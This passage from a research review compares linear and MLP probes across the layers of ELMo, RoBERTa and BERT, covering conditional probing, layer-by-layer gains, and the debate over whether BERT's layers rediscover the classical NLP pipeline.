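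They ran their linear probes on ELMo and RoBERTa-base. The labels came from OntoNotes, except for sentiment, and included coarse and fine part-of-speech tags, the dependency relation of each word to its head, and named entities. They measured performance in bits, as the reduction in the probe's uncertainty about the label. Their results for ELMo on these four tasks were:

| Task | Baselined, layer 1 | Baselined, layer 2 | Conditional, layer 1 | Conditional, layer 2 |
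|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse tags (17) | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Fine tags | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Dependency relation | 0.99 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Named entities | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.24 |

Layer 1 still leads layer 2 on tagging, but its lead shrinks from 0.04 bits to 0.02 on coarse tags and 0.01 on fine tags. This supports Hewitt and Liang's hypothesis, since much of layer 1's advantage disappears once both layers have equal access to the word. For dependency relations, the lead shrinks only from 0.18 to 0.13 bits, so most of layer 1's advantage there comes from something else.

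In RoBERTa, baselined probing shows that part-of-speech information declines in the later layers. Conditional probing shows that these layers mainly lose the information that the word vector already contained and keep the rest. With conditional probing, the difference between layers also shrinks for dependency relations, but the entity results don't change.

The method would work with MLPs too. Hewitt and colleagues list MLPs with one hidden layer among the probes that meet their mathematical conditions, and they prove that a more flexible family of probes never leaves more uncertainty than a simpler family it contains. But this doesn't mean that a layer adds more when an MLP does the reading. Let H_lin and H_MLP be the uncertainty that remains with each probe, B the word vector and h the layer's vector. The MLP's conditional score minus the linear probe's is

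[H_lin(T | B, h) − H_MLP(T | B, h)] − [H_lin(T | B) − H_MLP(T | B)]

The first bracket is the MLP's lead when it has both vectors, and the second is its lead on the word alone. In theory, neither can be negative, but their difference can be. The Czech tagging experiment by Rosa and colleagues suggests that the difference would sometimes be negative, because their MLP's lead in accuracy was larger on context-free vectors than on contextual ones. In that case, conditional probing would give the layer a lower score with an MLP than with a linear probe.

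### Gains from one layer to the next

Kunz and Kuhlmann (2022), in *Where Does Linguistic Information Emerge in Neural Language Models?*, asked at which layer new information first appears, rather than which layer has the most. They compared each layer with the one before it:

gain(i) = accuracy([hᵢ; hᵢ₋₁]) − accuracy(hᵢ₋₁)

They then divided each layer's gain by the sum of all the positive gains to get its share of the total. The only kind of probe was an MLP with 64 hidden units, trained for ten passes on 1,000 sentences, with results averaged over ten random seeds. They probed seven BERT-base models, each trained on a different language.

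Two pairs of tasks tested whether harder information appears in later layers. The first pair splits tagging into words that have their most frequent tag and words that don't. If "back" is usually an adverb in the corpus, the noun "back" in "my back hurts" belongs to the second group. The tasks in the other pair are to predict the distance from a word to its head and to its grandparent (the head's own head). In "Mary ate red apples", the head of "red" is "apples", one word to the right, and its grandparent is "ate", one word to the left.

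| Task | Best layer, accuracy | Best layer, conditional on the word | Layer with the largest gain | Share of gain in layers 1 to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most frequent tag | 3.6 | 7.3 | 2.1 | 76% |
| Other tags | 6.1 | 7.6 | 1.3 | 77% |
| Head | 6.1 | 6.7 | 2.1 | 67% |
| Grandparent | 6.7 | 7.0 | 2.0 | 61% |

On average over the seven models, accuracy peaks in the middle of the network, though the first three layers contribute most of the gain, and conditional probing moves the best layer deeper, as Hewitt and colleagues found. They also suggested that the information in deeper layers concerns words whose tags can't be guessed from the word form. If so, conditional accuracy should peak later on the less frequent tags than on the most frequent ones, but in four of the seven models it peaked earlier.

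The results also vary a lot between models. For the most frequent tags, the best layer under conditional probing is layer 3 for Turkish and layer 11 for Swedish. Kunz and Kuhlmann don't attribute this difference to the languages, because the models also differ in their training data. They conclude that the patterns are not robust.

Kunz and Kuhlmann's tasks would suit a comparison of linear and MLP probes. Memorizing each word's usual tag doesn't help a probe when the word has a less frequent tag, so a gap between the probes on those words would be better evidence of nonlinear information than a gap on all words. Predicting the distance to the head uses only one word's vector, so a linear probe wouldn't have the handicap it has on tasks that use pairs of words. However, Kunz and Kuhlmann trained no linear probe, so their results don't show the size of the gap at any layer.

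### The claim that BERT's layers follow a pipeline

The best-known result about BERT's layers is the claim in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (Tenney, Das and Pavlick, 2019) that BERT handles linguistic tasks in the same order as a traditional language-processing system: tagging, parsing, entities, semantic roles and then coreference. The paper used the MLP probe from edge probing and did not compare it with a linear probe.

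Their first measure lets the probe read a weighted sum of all the layers and learns the weights during training. The average layer number under those weights indicates how deep the useful information is. The second measure trains a series of probes. The first has only the word-piece embeddings, the next also has layer 1, the next also has layer 2, and so on. If S(ℓ) is the F1 score with layers up to ℓ, then

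Δ(ℓ) = S(ℓ) − S(ℓ − 1)

expected layer = Σ ℓ Δ(ℓ) / Σ Δ(ℓ), summed from layer 1

If a probe scored 90 with layer 0, 94 with layers 0 to 1, and 96 with layers 0 to 2, the improvements would be 4 and 2, and the expected layer would be (1 × 4 + 2 × 2) / 6, or about 1.3. This calculation leaves out everything the probe gets right from the embeddings. For tagging, that was 89% of the words, so the expected layer describes only a small, harder group of words.

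The broad order was the same on BERT-base and BERT-large, but the place of named entities in it is doubtful. Tenney and colleagues found that the probe could label many entities by layer 1 but kept improving into the high layers. The two measures also give quite different depths. On the 24-layer BERT-large, most of the improvement comes in layers 1 to 7, but the learned weights concentrate on layers 9 to 20. Individual sentences can depart from the order too. In a sentence about a player who "smoked Toronto", the probe first labelled Toronto a place and relabelled it an organization (the team) only after identifying its semantic role.

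Later work questioned whether a single layer describes a task well and whether tasks follow one order across layers. *What's so special about BERT's layers?* (2020) used edge probing on a Dutch BERT and multilingual BERT, with one probe on each single layer and another on a weighted sum of that layer and the earlier ones. Even within tagging, different kinds of tags were easiest to predict from different layers. Niu, Lu and Penn (2022) re-examined the earlier probes in *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?* and found no conclusive support for a pipeline-like separation. They argued that layer depth alone is a poor explanation and proposed a probe that also accounts for word position, training round and random seed.

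Neither side of the pipeline dispute measured the gap between linear and MLP probes, but the dispute affects how to interpret a gap measured at a single layer. Ray Choudhury and Kalra probed only the top layer of BERT. If the pipeline claim is right, that layer is far past the best one for tagging and closer to the best one for roles. On ELMo, the gap is larger away from the best layer, so probing only BERT's top layer might overstate the tagging gap more than the role gap. If Niu and colleagues are right, the order of the layers is not reliable enough to correct for this.

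### What both probes have been run on in BERT

The choice of layer can matter as much as the choice of probe. On the English Web Treebank, Liu and colleagues' linear probe on BERT-base's best layer scored slightly higher than Ray Choudhury and Kalra's MLP on its top layer. The studies trained their probes differently, but a linear probe on a better layer may well beat an MLP on the top one.

Acs and colleagues compared linear and MLP probes on multilingual BERT models and found similar accuracy on average across 247 tasks about word forms. Each probe's input was a learned weighted sum of the embedding layer and the 12 other layers, so a linear probe could put more weight on the layers that suit it, and an MLP could weight them differently. The similar averages can therefore hide a gap between the probes on particular layers.

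Li and Subramani ran linear and MLP probes at every layer of BERT and newer models to predict words' dictionary forms and inflection. The two probes were about equally accurate on inflection at every layer. On dictionary forms, the MLP's accuracy fell less with depth than the linear probe's, so its lead grew in later layers.

None of these studies trains both linear and MLP probes at every layer of BERT on tagging, dependencies, semantic roles or named entities. Only Hewitt and Liang compare the two probes layer by layer on tagging and dependency heads, and their table covers ELMo. None of the studies makes a layer-by-layer comparison for semantic roles or named entities.
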